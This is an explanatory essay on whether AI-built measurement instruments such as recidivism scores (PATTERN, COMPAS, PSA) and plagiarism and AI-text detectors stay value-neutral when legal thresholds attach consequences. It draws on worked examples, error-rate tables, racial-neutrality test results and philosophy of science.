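# Whether AI-built measurements can stay value-neutral when legal consequences follow from their thresholds

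## Instruments, scores, cut points and legal consequences

Courts, prisons, universities and online platforms often use scores to sort people and works. A prison service may score each prisoner's chance of a new arrest after release. A university may run an essay through software that estimates how much of it a machine wrote. An instrument is a fixed procedure that turns facts about a person or a work into a score. It is AI-built when statistical fitting, machine learning or a language model set its weights, features or scale. Many institutions then act on the score, for example by granting early release below a certain number or holding a misconduct hearing above one. The cut point, or threshold, is the number at which the treatment changes. The legal consequence is the penalty, benefit, duty or presumption that a law or binding rule attaches to that threshold.

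Vendors, public agencies and many scholars defend this arrangement by arguing that the AI only measures and humans make the value judgments. If they are right, anyone who dislikes the outcome should take it up with the legislature or the judge rather than criticize the instrument. Critics reply that value judgments enter much earlier, when someone chooses what to count. A hypothetical case, followed from start to finish, shows where the two sides disagree.

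### From construct to consequence

Daniel Ross, 27, is serving three years for burglary. His state's legislature has passed a law that releases prisoners six months early unless they are at "high risk of reoffending".

Risk of reoffending is the construct, the property that the instrument's developers set out to measure. Nobody can observe it, so developers must infer it from things they can see. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, contrast such constructs with a person's height. Each ruler reading equals the true height plus an error, and if the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches the true height. Even measuring height requires decisions about shoes and about how to measure people who use wheelchairs.

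The legislature chose the construct when it wrote the phrase into the statute, but it left open what counts as reoffending. The corrections department and the firm it hires therefore choose an operationalization, an observable stand-in for the construct. They use any new arrest within two years of release. Jacobs and Wallach report a two-year arrest definition for a real tool, COMPAS, a commercial risk and needs assessment that courts and corrections agencies use in several US states. Other definitions were available, and *Forks Over Knives* (2020) points out that the choice affects the mathematics, because modeling the time until a person reoffends takes a different type of model from estimating the probability of reoffending within five years.

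The firm next chooses candidate features, the facts about Ross that could go into the score, from the prison files. It then fits a regression, a statistical method for finding how strongly each fact is associated with the outcome, to the records of 20,000 people whom the state released earlier, and the fit determines the weights. Ross gets 3 points for being under 30, 4 for two earlier convictions, 2 for once breaking the terms of his supervision and 2 for having had no job at the time of his arrest. Adding the points involves no choice, so anyone with the file and the weights would get the same raw total of 11.

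A total of 11 means little by itself, so the firm normalizes it by ranking it against the scores of a norm group, in this case the 20,000 earlier prisoners. Ross's total is higher than 64 percent of theirs, which puts him in the seventh tenth from the bottom, so his report shows a 7 on a scale of 1 to 10. The firm chose the norm group, and with a different one the same 11 points could have produced a 5.

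The department now labels scores of 1 to 3 "low", 4 to 6 "medium" and 7 to 10 "high". The cut point that matters to Ross is 7, which the department's director chose. In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, Zieky and Perie explain that testing organizations have panels of judges propose provisional cut scores, which authorized policymakers then adjust and put into force. They state bluntly that there is no "true" cut score that a perfect panel could find.

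The legislature also set the last step, which keeps a prisoner rated "high" in prison for the extra six months unless the parole board gives written reasons for releasing him. In Ross's case the board gives none. Without the old supervision breach, he would have had 9 points, a score of 6 and an earlier release. Elected officials made the first and last choices, the department and its contractor made nearly all the others, and a machine set the weights.

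Many US courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when they decide whether a defendant may wait for trial at home. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an organization that supports its use, explains the scoring in *How the PSA Works*. Nine factors, such as age at arrest and earlier failures to appear in court, earn points towards three predicted outcomes: a missed court date, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. A conversion table turns the points for each of the first two into a score from 1 to 6, and the points for the third into a "violence flag" that is either present or absent. APPR explains that researchers picked the nine factors after testing which ones predicted best. But each locality has to write its own Release Conditions Matrix, the policy that matches scores to conditions of release, before using the tool.

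### "AI measures, humans decide"

That matrix institutionalises the division of labour, and its defenders make a substantial case for it. They argue that the likelihood of a defendant missing court is a question of fact, which a large body of records answers better than one official's hunch. In their view, people who answer to voters should decide how much risk the public should bear for the sake of a defendant's liberty, because that depends on values. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) describes this split in economic terms, with machines supplying prediction and humans supplying judgment wherever nobody can write the goal of a decision in code. In its model, people also risk handing some decisions to machines even when human input would have made those decisions better.

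The most obvious attraction is consistency. Two defendants with the same record get the same score whoever is on duty, and APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) protect this consistency by forbidding staff to calculate scores by hand. Fresno County's public leaflet, *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, promotes the tool for its transparency as well as its consistency. Another attraction is expertise. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, an otherwise rather sceptical explainer, reports a simulation on five years of New York City arrest data in which replacing human judgment with a model in bail decisions could have cut pretrial jailing by 40 percent with no effect on crime rates. The division between statistics and matrix should also allow democratic control of values, because a county that wants to release more people can change its matrix without changing the statistics.

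APPR says the PSA "does not replace judicial discretion", and Washington Courts' *Pretrial Risk Assessment Primer* (2019) likewise describes pretrial tools as designed to inform judges. Slobogin (2023), who defends risk algorithms, would give judges less freedom. He argues that the algorithms can greatly reduce prison and jail populations, but will not reach their full potential unless judges must normally endorse the results. Judicial discretion is in tension with consistency, since the benefit of consistent scores shrinks as judges depart from them more.

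On the other side, Green (2020), in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, finds hidden discretion in four places: defining risk, producing input data, setting thresholds and responding to predictions. Someone who defends separating measurement from decision can accept the last two, because that separation already leaves thresholds and responses to humans. The first two are harder to answer, because the usual account treats them as part of the measurement.

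### Three kinds of tool

Recidivism scores estimate whether a person will offend again, or at least come to official notice again. COMPAS combines a person's criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency in a regression and reports a number from 1 to 10. PATTERN, the risk tool of the US Bureau of Prisons, adds up points and sorts prisoners into four categories, which affect how early they can be released. Such tools spread quickly in the 2010s. According to Green, a quarter of the US population lived in a jurisdiction with a pretrial risk assessment in 2017, up from a tenth in 2013.

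A plagiarism checker compares a submission with a reference corpus of earlier texts and reports how much of it matches. An AI-text detector looks for signs that a language model produced the prose. Turnitin sells both, and its *Using the AI Writing Report* describes the two percentages as independent of each other. The AI percentage covers only "qualifying text", meaning prose sentences in a longer piece, so it excludes poems, code and bullet points. Turnitin warns that its AI score should not be the sole basis for action against a student, and the University of Melbourne's staff guide *Turnitin* (2026) adds that neither percentage shows whether misconduct took place.

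Content-similarity tools compare one song, image, video or program with another or with a whole library. YouTube's Content ID checks uploads against files that rights holders supply, and a match can block a video or redirect its advertising income. In copyright suits, expert witnesses use software to compare melodies or source code. The construct, degree of copying, is harder to define than an arrest because copyright protects only some parts of a work.

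### Three grades of "AI-built"

Instruments labeled "AI-built" involve very different amounts of machine work. Point scales whose weights come from regression, like Ross's, involve relatively little. If the owner publishes such a scale, a lawyer can read the whole instrument on one sheet of paper.

Some classifiers learn their own features. Dell and Rambachan (2026) explain in *The Measurement Revolution?* that a neural network adjusts millions or billions of parameters to perform a task, without anyone having to specify which features of the input it should keep. Inspecting the parameters afterwards generally does not show how the network arrives at its output. The paper describes a model that used defendants' mug shots to predict whom judges would detain. Much of its success came from something in the pictures that known facial features did not explain, and it took a further procedure to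 identify two of the features involved, "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced".

The third grade consists of instruments that a language model designs or applies. A university might ask a model to draft a rubric for originality and then mark 5,000 essays against it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines language models as judges using measurement theory, which distinguishes defining a vague idea precisely from turning that definition into a scoring procedure. A language model can now do both. Dell and Rambachan note that it can draft many plausible rubrics for the same idea, each with a slightly different boundary, but cannot determine which one fits the question. The machine sets the weights in the first grade, also chooses the features in the second, and can also define the concept in the third, so the claim that AI "only measures" covers more of the process each time.

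### Errors, base rates and AUC

Suppose the state releases 100 prisoners regardless of their scores and watches what happens. They resemble the norm group, so 40 of them score 7 or more.

| | New arrest within two years | No new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High" (7–10) | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| "Low" or "medium" (1–6) | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The 20 people in the "high" row with no new arrest are false positives, and the 10 people in the row below with a new arrest are false negatives. The false positive rate is 20 out of the 70 people with no new arrest, or 29 percent. It is easy to confuse with the share of people in the "high" category who are false positives, which is 50 percent.

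The base rate is the share of the whole group with the outcome, here 30 percent. For PATTERN, it depends heavily on which outcome is measured. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) followed 40,293 people after their release from federal prison. Within three years, 44.8 percent met the definition of general recidivism and 17.2 percent met the definition of violent recidivism. Base rates change what an error rate means. If Ross's instrument kept its error rates but only 5 people in 100 were arrested again, about 30 of the 100 would still be rated "high", and only about three of those 30 would be true positives.

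They also make overall accuracy a poor guide. The table has 70 correct classifications out of 100, but a rule that put nobody in "high" would also get 70 right. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8 percent accurate. Melanoma is so rare that an app that never detected it could be about as accurate across the general population.

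A score is calibrated if the share of people with that score who have the outcome matches the probability the developer assigned to that score. If the firm had predicted that half of "high" prisoners would face a new arrest, the figures in the table would match that prediction.

AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table's two rows alone give 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs of one person with a new arrest and one without. In 1,000 of them the person with the new arrest is in the higher row, and in 900 the two share a row, which counts as half. The AUC is therefore 1,450 / 2,100, or 0.69, which is ordinary for the field. The Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *Connecticut Pretrial Tool Assessment Report* (2019) put most existing tools in the high 0.60s or low 0.70s,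 while the National Institute of Justice reports 0.745 to 0.776 for PATTERN. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so even an excellent AUC can't be used to decide where the cut point should go.

### What a legal consequence adds

A two-point error in Ross's score matters little in a psychologist's study of 20,000 people, but it matters to Ross. *Line Drawing in the Dark* (Kolber, 2021) calls a legal relationship smooth when a gradual change in the input brings a gradual change in the output, and bumpy when a small change in the input sometimes has no effect and sometimes a large one. Cut points make legal relationships bumpy. In the *PSA Scoring Grids* published by the NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers, a violent charge adds 2 points towards the violence flag, or 3 if the defendant is 20 or younger, and the flag appears at 4. A defendant with that charge and one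 earlier conviction for a non-violent offence, which adds another point, gets the flag at 20 but not at 21.

A person can also contest a yes-or-no decision, and can challenge more than the arithmetic behind it. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describe an employer who interprets a forecast that an applicant will not stay long as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the application. The forecast can be accurate even if neither the interpretation nor the rejection is supported. Ross's lawyer could similarly argue that new arrests partly reflect where the police patrol, or that a score of 7 does not justify six more months in prison. A person can also object that a score does not meet the legal standard of proof. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* on AI detection notes that the university decides misconduct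 cases on the balance of probabilities, and concludes that a detector score cannot meet that standard.

Kolber asks readers to imagine a hundred women lined up by height and to say where "tall" begins. They cannot sensibly answer until they know the purpose, such as reaching a shelf or playing professional basketball. What counts as "high risk" also depends on the decision being made. A score of 7 might be high enough to justify giving Ross a place on a treatment course but too low to justify keeping him in prison for another six months.

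## What it means to call a measurement value-neutral

If "high risk" depends on the decision someone has to make, the label on Ross's report is hardly neutral. A defender of the instrument can accept this and still insist that the 11 points behind the label are neutral. People who say so mean several different things, some of which are true of a prison score and some of which are false even for a simple instrument like a bathroom scale.

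### Four senses of neutrality

In one sense, a measurement is value-neutral if the people who built the instrument didn't rely on moral, political or aesthetic values in deciding what to measure and how. They could still rely on cognitive values such as simplicity and explanatory power, since every scientist does.

Value-neutrality can also mean equal treatment, which is what the official tests of PATTERN for "racial and ethnic neutrality" examine. Equal treatment can mean that the same facts earn everyone the same score, or that the instrument makes mistakes equally often about each group. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Johnson describes a 2016 analysis of more than 7,000 uses of COMPAS by the news organization ProPublica, which found that the program was almost twice as likely to wrongly label black defendants as future criminals as it was white defendants. Researchers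 then proved that when two groups have different base rates, no imperfect instrument can be calibrated for both and also have equal false positive and false negative rates across the groups, so anyone who asks for equal treatment has to specify which kind they want.

A score is conditionally neutral if, once someone has fixed the definitions, anyone who applies them gets the same number, whatever their values.

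The most demanding sense, even effects, requires that using the instrument not advance some values or interests at the expense of others. Ratti and Russo argue in *Science and Values* that seemingly neutral concepts and methods can promote particular values whether or not scientists want them to. They cite mainstream economics, which long did not treat housewives' contribution as proper labour.

| | Weighing scale | IQ score | Recidivism score | Plagiarism percentage |
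|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-free construction | Very nearly | No: developers decide which abilities count as intelligence | No: developers decide what counts as reoffending | Doubtful: developers decide whether quotations count as matches |
| Equal treatment | Yes | Same questions for all, but some people know the language better | Same points for the same record, but error rates can differ by group | Same matching rule for all, but some subjects use more stock phrases |
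| Conditional neutrality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the same corpus and settings |
| Even effects | Not if an airline charges by weight | Not if a school admits by score | Not if a prison releases by score | Not if a university punishes by score |

If a measurement had to affect everyone equally to be value-neutral, no measurement would qualify once somebody attached a consequence to it. An airline that charges passengers by weight makes heavy people pay more, however accurate its scales are. Uneven effects are a reason to reconsider the policy, but they don't by themselves show a fault in the measurement.

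All four instruments pass the test of conditional neutrality, but passing is no evidence that an instrument measures what it is meant to measure. An instrument that estimated the risk of reoffending by counting the letters in a prisoner's surname would also pass, because everyone would agree on the score.

### Weber and Nagel

The classical defence of neutral measurement comes from the German sociologist Max Weber's *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* (1904). Weber wanted to explain how a journal he had taken over with two colleagues could both publish social science and comment on legislation. He argued that an empirical science can establish whether a means will achieve an end, what else the means will bring about, and which other values pursuing the end would sacrifice. It can also check whether a person's ideals are consistent, but it cannot establish what anyone should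 do, and the choice among ideals belongs to the person who acts. Weber thought a sound proof should convince even a reader from a distant culture who rejects the investigator's ethics, which is an early version of conditional neutrality.

By this standard, a statistician can estimate for the legislature in Ross's state how many new arrests it would prevent by holding everyone who scores 7 or more, and how many of those people would never have faced another arrest. Recommending that the legislature hold them would go beyond her role as a statistician.

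In *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics* (1917), Weber asked investigators to keep the facts strictly apart from their own evaluations of them, though he accepted that values determine which problems social scientists study. He thought the worst abuse was "letting the facts speak for themselves", which lets a lecturer push an opinion with special force. He also argued that technical words such as "adaptation" can hide evaluations. In the biological sense, he wrote, the few Indians around Salt Lake were as well or as poorly adapted as the many Mormons who came later. Someone who calls the Mormons better adapted is admiring their numbers and achievements, while someone else may prefer life in the desert.

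In *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*, the American philosopher of science Ernest Nagel (1961) draws a distinction that suits defenders of measurement well. He imagines an investigator deciding whether an animal is anaemic, meaning it has fewer red blood cells than normal. The normal number varies with age and altitude, so the investigator must judge the animal against a rather vague standard. Nagel calls this a characterizing value judgment. Someone who adds that anaemia is undesirable makes an appraising value judgment. A person can make the first judgment without the second, but to deplore an animal's anaemia consistently, they must be able to establish that the animal has it.

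Nagel saw no good reason to think that characterizing something and appraising it were inseparable in principle. He did concede that people who use words such as "cruel" and "deceitful" normally do both at once, as does a physicist who calls a pump inefficient. He also accepted that an experimenter who weighs the harm of one mistake against another is making an appraising judgment.

On this view, "Ross has 11 points" characterizes him, and "Ross should stay in prison" appraises what he might do. "Ross is likely to reoffend" fits the comparison with anaemia less well. For Nagel, a characterizing judgment estimates how far a case matches a type that is "commonly recognized (and more or less clearly defined)". Physiologists roughly agree about what anaemia is, but officials may disagree about whether a missed appointment with a supervision officer counts as reoffending, and more data about Ross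 would not settle that disagreement.

Nagel wrote when many philosophers of science defended neutrality. *A Historical Perspective on Values* (Franco 2024) defines their thesis as the view that scientific statements provide no deductive or inductive grounds for value judgments. In related work, Franco connects the arguments of Nagel and others with noncognitivism, the theory that value judgments express emotions or commands rather than describe the world. Many philosophers reject noncognitivism, but a defender of Ross's instrument needs only the weaker claim that people can agree on a score while disagreeing about values.

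### Thick concepts and mixed claims

The British philosopher Bernard Williams used the term "thick concepts" for those expressed by words such as "cruel", "coward", "lie" and "brutality". Words such as "right" and "ought" express thin ones. In a passage that Scanlon quotes, Williams describes the application of thick concepts as both action-guiding and world-guided. If a thick concept applies, someone often has a reason to act, but people can apply it wrongly because it has to fit the facts. For example, a soldier who stayed at his post under fire was not a coward, even if his comrades dislike him.

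In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, Putnam (2002) used concepts such as "cruel" to attack the idea that facts and values form two separate classes. Nagel thought a careful writer could divide "cruel" into a description and a disapproval. Putnam argued that nobody can produce the separate description, because a person who could not see what is bad about cruelty would not know which new acts to call cruel.

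In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova calls a scientific hypothesis mixed if it makes an empirical claim about a cause or a statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgment. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is mixed because a researcher first has to decide whether well-being consists of pleasant feelings, satisfaction with one's life or flourishing.

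That decision also limits what the researcher can find. Alexandrova points out that someone who measures only pleasant feelings cannot discover a tortured artist who is doing well. Similarly, a firm that defines reoffending as a new arrest cannot discover a burglar who returned to burglary without being arrested. Alexandrova would still keep mixed claims in science, as long as researchers are open about the values in them.

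### "Plagiarism", "risk" and "dangerous"

Plagiarism fits Williams's account well. A committee can wrongly find plagiarism, for instance by accusing a student of copying an article that came out after she submitted her essay. A correct finding gives the university a reason to act. Whether copying counts as plagiarism also depends on a norm. A lawyer who pastes a standard clause into a contract has used someone else's words without credit, but few people would call it plagiarism, because lawyers don't owe one another credit for standard clauses. A count of matching words could be the same for the lawyer and a student who cheated.

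"Dangerous" is thick too, at least when officials apply it to people. It describes what someone may do and implies that others should take precautions. "Risk" is less clearly thick. In ordinary speech people run a risk of losing money but have a chance of winning it, so the word implies that the outcome is bad. Statisticians routinely use it without that implication, and replacing "risk of a new arrest" with "probability of a new arrest" changes very little. But an official who calls the risk high is again making an evaluation.

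A tool could therefore report a plain quantity instead. Such quantities are sometimes called thin, which is confusing because Williams's thin concepts are mainly evaluative and describe very little. A plagiarism checker could report that 18 percent of an essay's words occur in strings of eight or more words that also occur in its reference corpus. Ross's report could replace "high" with the fact that half of the released prisoners who scored 7 or more were arrested again within two years. This would be an improvement, because a prisoner could then accept the number and dispute what the board infers from it.

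It would not remove the thick concept, however. The statute in Ross's state refers to reoffending, and a university's rules refer to plagiarism, so somebody still has to decide how the number relates to the word in the rule. If the developers don't, a parole board will, perhaps in the few minutes it has for each file. Weber's complaint about facts that speak for themselves also applies. A report could give the probability that a prisoner will be arrested again and omit the probability that he will find a job. Even if every statement in it were true and purely descriptive, the board would get a one-sided picture.

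### Conditional neutrality, premise by premise

Conditional neutrality lets a defender keep the thick concept by putting it in an if-clause. Alexandrova, who rejects the strategy, states it clearly: "If T is operationalized as O, then C". T is the thick concept, O is the operationalization and C is the causal or statistical finding. Adapted to Ross's score, the argument goes like this:

1. People disagree about what "risk of reoffending" means, partly because their values differ.
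2. Once someone has fixed the outcome, features, weights and norm group, Ross's score follows from his file.
3. Anyone who applies those definitions correctly gets the same score, whatever their values.
4. A person who says "If these definitions capture the risk of reoffending, Ross's risk score is 7" does not thereby endorse the definitions.
5. A statement is neutral if people can accept it whatever their values and it commits them to no disputed value.
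6. The conditional statement about Ross is therefore neutral.

This is a good argument for a point scale like Ross's, but premise 3 excludes some other instruments. A language model marking an essay against a rubric might give it 62 on Monday and 68 on Tuesday, so two people who agree on every definition can end up with different numbers.

But a parole board needs an unconditional statement that Ross is at high risk before it can keep him in prison, so someone has to assert that the definitions capture what the legislature meant. Alexandrova objects that the choice of definition was the matter in dispute. She considers three ways of choosing without taking sides. Researchers could use the community's own definition, but members of a community disagree with one another, and any method of resolving their disagreement is normative. Researchers could report results for every definition, but there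 are far too many, and picking the plausible ones would require a value judgment. Or they could leave the choice to moral philosophers or democratic decision makers.

Defenders of AI-built instruments usually give this third answer. They concede that values settle the definition but say that the definition comes before the measurement, much as a scale is still neutral even though governments agreed on the kilogram. Scientists have similarly told Alexandrova that working out what well-being truly is isn't their job. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova calls this attitude a big mistake.

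Part of Alexandrova's reason is that value judgments keep coming up after the initial definition. Researchers who define well-being as authentic happiness, for example, need an account of authenticity before they can measure it. Her main objection is that the arrangement wastes what scientists know, not that it is impractical, since an ethicist could join the laboratory and make each of these judgments. Developmental psychologists consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being because they know what institutions do to orphans. Similarly, a firm that builds risk scores may know how many arrests end without a charge, which would help in deciding whether an arrest should count.

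*Reformed division of labor for the science of wellbeing* contrasts three views of how to divide the work between philosophy and measurement. Coherentists such as Alexandrova want the two to proceed together, a second camp would derive measures from philosophers' theories, and a third would rely on direct measures of well-being.

Whether the third answer works for a recidivism score depends on who made the choices. If the legislature had written "a new felony conviction within two years" into the statute, the firm would have had much less to decide, and Ross could fairly be told to take his objection to the legislature. But the legislature wrote only "reoffending", and the department and the firm settled the rest. The values are outside the arithmetic, but some of the people who supplied them say that they only measure.

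People may not have noticed that a measurement they use depends on a value judgment. Alexandrova calls this danger inattention and gives the example of a UK Treasury economist who told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

Sometimes the choice of definition makes no difference. Alexandrova recommends checking whether a finding holds under all the conceptions in dispute, which would give it "objectivity on the cheap". If Ross scored 7 whether the firm predicted arrests, convictions or returns to prison, he would gain little by challenging its use of arrests. If he scored only 5 when it predicted convictions, the choice of arrests would account for the six months he lost. When the definitions give different results like this, Alexandrova wants the people affected to have a say in which one the researchers use.

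### Values in the design of algorithms

Conditional neutrality assumes a finished instrument, whereas Johnson examines how the instrument is designed. She distinguishes three things people might mean by a value-free algorithm. The crudest is that human values have no influence on it at all, which is false because the data reflect existing social patterns, including unjust ones. A more careful version is that engineers keep values out of the design, whatever the data are like. Commercial pressure may stop them, but better engineers might resist it. The third is that a superhuman engineer with no selfish interests could keep values out, and Johnson concludes that even this engineer could not.

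Johnson's argument starts from the fact that data alone never single out one conclusion. Many formulas fit the same arrest records, so an engineer has to add assumptions. A defender of neutrality will say the engineer should choose them by purely scientific virtues, such as accuracy, simplicity and consistency with accepted theories. Johnson answers with an argument from the philosopher Helen Longino, who listed other virtues that sometimes conflict with these. For example, simplicity counts in favour of a theory with few kinds of things in it, while "ontological heterogeneity" counts in favour of one that allows for many. The engineer needs a reason to prefer one virtue to another, and Johnson argues that the reason will depend on the program's purpose and the society that uses it.

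Johnson illustrates the point with the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. Twenty years later, research showed that women were taking nearly twice as much as they should, and many were unfit to drive the next morning. She blames a preference for simplicity among researchers who took the male body as the standard case. One could reply that the researchers may simply have done bad science, since separate doses would have been more accurate and accuracy is a traditional scientific virtue.

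Her point about loss functions is harder to answer. A loss function is the formula that determines how much each error counts when a machine fits a model to data. An engineer who wants it to reflect real losses has to decide which losses matter, and to whom. Using a standard formula doesn't avoid this decision, because many standard formulas treat overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, even though they have very different consequences for a prisoner.

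A defender of value-neutrality can argue more narrowly that the algorithm should only produce probabilities. The company behind COMPAS describes five steps in managing a case and places its tool in the first, assessment, leaving practitioners to interpret the results, plan, act and evaluate. Johnson grants, for the sake of argument, that assigning a probability to a hypothesis on fixed evidence could be value-free. But most machine-learning programs also classify cases, and even one that stops at a probability depends on a method that somebody had to design. These points don't refute conditional neutrality, because two people with opposite politics can still enter the same answers into COMPAS and get the same score, although they might have disagreed about many of the choices made in designing it.

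## What a recidivism score predicts, and from which facts

The Justice Department publishes the complete scoring sheet for PATTERN, the US Bureau of Prisons' risk tool, and checks the scores against what happened to prisoners after their release. Readers can therefore see how design choices affect particular people. The National Institute of Justice, the Department's research agency, describes the tool as assessing people's "risk of engaging in crime" after they leave federal custody. Like the firm that built Ross's instrument, PATTERN's developers needed an observable stand-in for engaging in crime. Machine-learning researchers call this stand-in the label.

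### Two labels, two lists of risky people

PATTERN has a general scale and a violent scale, each with separate versions for men and women. General recidivism means any new arrest or return to federal custody within three years of release. Drunk driving counts, but other traffic offences do not. As the Council on Criminal Justice (2024) explains, an arrest counts even if no charge or conviction follows. A return to prison for a technical violation, which means breaking a condition of release and need not be a crime, also counts. Violent recidivism means a new arrest within three years for homicide, sexual assault, robbery, assault, a weapons offence or another violent act.

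The two scales use almost the same facts but weigh them differently. The longest criminal history adds 40 points to a man's score on the general scale and 15 on the violent one, while serious violence in the last five years adds 7 on the general scale and 14 on the violent one. Carl and Tom are hypothetical prisoners who both finished high school, which takes off 2 points. Carl is 45 and has a very long record with no violence in it. Tom is 35 and has a short record, but is in prison for a violent offence and committed serious violence three years ago. They score zero on everything else.

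| | General scale | Violent scale |
|---|---|---|
| Carl | 14 (age) + 40 (record) − 2 = 52, "medium" | 8 (age) + 15 (record) − 2 = 21, "low" |
| Tom | 21 (age) + 8 (record) + 12 (violence) − 2 = 39, "low" | 12 (age) + 3 (record) + 21 (violence) − 2 = 34, "high" |

Carl is the riskier man on one scale and Tom on the other. Both results are correct given their labels, so conditional neutrality still holds, but someone had to choose which label to use. The Bureau uses both scales and puts a man in its higher-risk group if either rates him "medium" or "high". The National Institute of Justice calculated scores for 35,136 men released in the 2019 fiscal year. If the Bureau had used only the violent scale, 2,445 of them would have moved to the lower-risk group, whose eligible members earn extra credit towards early release.

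### The tests of "racial and ethnic neutrality"

The First Step Act, the 2018 law behind PATTERN, requires regular tests of the tool, including for racial and ethnic neutrality. The Institute's consultants first predict recidivism from the score alone, then add race to the calculation. If the score works the same way for every racial group, adding race does not change the prediction. If Black men with a given score return to custody or face a new arrest less often than white men with the same score, the tool overpredicts for Black men relative to white men. The tool can give a group higher average scores and still pass this test if the group's recidivism rate is correspondingly higher.

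In the Department's earlier tests, the general tool overpredicted for Black men by 2 to 3 percent relative to white men, while the violent tool underpredicted by 4 to 5 percent. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) repeated these tests for people released in fiscal 2018, and the Institute's August 2024 review did so for fiscal 2019. The table shows the differences for men in percentage points. A minus sign means the tool overpredicted for that group, and an asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

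| Compared with white men with the same score | General, 2018 | General, 2019 | Violent, 2018 | Violent, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | −5.0 | −6.6 | +3.7 | +4.9 |
| Hispanic men | −6.0 | −4.3 | −0.9* | +1.3 |
| Native American men | +11.4 | +12.5 | −0.1* | +1.4* |
| Asian men | −5.0 | −9.3 | +1.4* | −2.1* |

Both gaps for Black men grew between the two years. For Black women, the general tool's overprediction grew from 6.9 to 7.9 points. The Institute calls this kind of disparity its leading concern about PATTERN. The Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) announced new cut points, partly to reduce racial disparities. They could not close these gaps, because the test uses point scores rather than the risk categories that the cut points set.

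A rough comparison shows that the answer to whether PATTERN is biased against Black men depends on the label. In the 2019 group, the general scale rated 59 percent of Black men and 38 percent of white men "medium" or "high", a ratio of about 1.6. Their actual rates of general recidivism were much closer, at 50 and 43 percent, a ratio of 1.2, so the scale overstated the difference between the groups. The violent scale also rated Black men "medium" or "high" about 1.6 times as often, but their rate of arrest for violence was 1.9 times as high, at 25 percent against 13, so that scale understated the difference.

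These figures do not show why the two labels produce such different racial gaps. The Institute suggests that changing arrest rates may be part of the reason. If police began arresting Black people less often for minor offences after the developers had collected their data, the general scale would start to overpredict. But it adds that a change over time cannot fully explain the result for Black women, because the tool already overpredicted for them in the data used to build it.

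The August 2024 review is also the latest, judging by *AG Reports on FSA*, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' list of official reports on the law. Everyone in the review left prison before PATTERN came into use in January 2020, so the consultants had to calculate their scores afterwards. The next review was due to include the first people whom the Bureau had scored before their release.

### Arrests and offences

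These tests compare scores with arrests, so a tool could pass them and still be wrong about who offends. Suppose 1,000 prisoners go home to the north side of a city and 1,000 to the south side, and 400 people in each group commit a new offence. Police patrol the north side more heavily, so they arrest 200 of the offenders there but only 120 on the south side.

An instrument fitted to these arrests would put the "risk of reoffending" at 20 percent on the north side and 12 percent on the south side. With a cut point of 15 percent and no other information, it would rate everyone from the north side "high" and nobody from the south side. It would pass the neutrality test, since both percentages accurately predict arrest. An instrument that gave all 2,000 people the same 16 percent would reflect the two groups' equal rates of offending, but it would fail the test because it would underpredict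 arrests on the north side and overpredict them on the south side, by 4 points each.

Unequal policing can also affect the inputs. When the same people next come before a parole board, those from the north side will tend to have longer records and therefore higher scores.

Bad labels are a problem outside prisons too. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a British welfare algorithm meant to detect fraud. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the government used any inaccuracy in a claim as the label, including honest mistakes.

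### The case for reconviction

In *Formal Statement of the American Civil Liberties Union*, submitted to the US Justice Department, Gerchick and Buskey (2022) argue that PATTERN should predict new convictions rather than arrests. In their view, arrests are a more reliable measure of police practices and priorities than of crime. They cite studies that found racial discrimination in traffic stops and searches, and point out that many arrests never lead to a conviction. They also object to counting technical violations, because officials watch people on supervision closely and often send them back to prison for minor breaches.

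The Department had given two reasons in 2020 for keeping rearrest in its definition of recidivism. It lacked the data to use convictions, and other federal agencies used a similar definition, which made recidivism figures easier to compare. The lack of data is a practical obstacle, though Gerchick and Buskey reply that the Department should at least know why each person returned to custody and could stop counting technical violations. Someone still has to make a value judgment about whether the benefit of comparable figures to officials and researchers justifies keeping a definition that may delay some prisoners' release.

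Measuring reconviction instead of rearrest would correct some errors but not others. Suppose that police on the north side also arrest 50 innocent people, and that the courts convict every guilty person who comes before them and nobody else. Counting arrests gives 250 people on the north side and 120 on the south side, while counting convictions gives 200 and 120. Convictions exclude the 50 innocent people but still leave out offenders the police did not catch, and the true figure is 400 on each side. Real courts also fail to convict some guilty people, and some cases take years, so reconviction would miss offences that rearrest picks up.

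The Department has looked into the change. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *FBOP Partners with UC Berkeley* (2023) announced that the university's data science professors and students would help the Bureau look beyond rearrest, which no other part of the Department had done. In August 2024 the National Institute of Justice hoped that reconviction data might reduce some of the racial gaps but did not know when any would be available. A January 2026 report by Congress's audit office, GAO's *Federal Prisons*, describes PATTERN 1.3, in use since 2022, as the most recent version. That version still defines recidivism as an arrest or a return to custody. The Bureau lists no report on the project's results.

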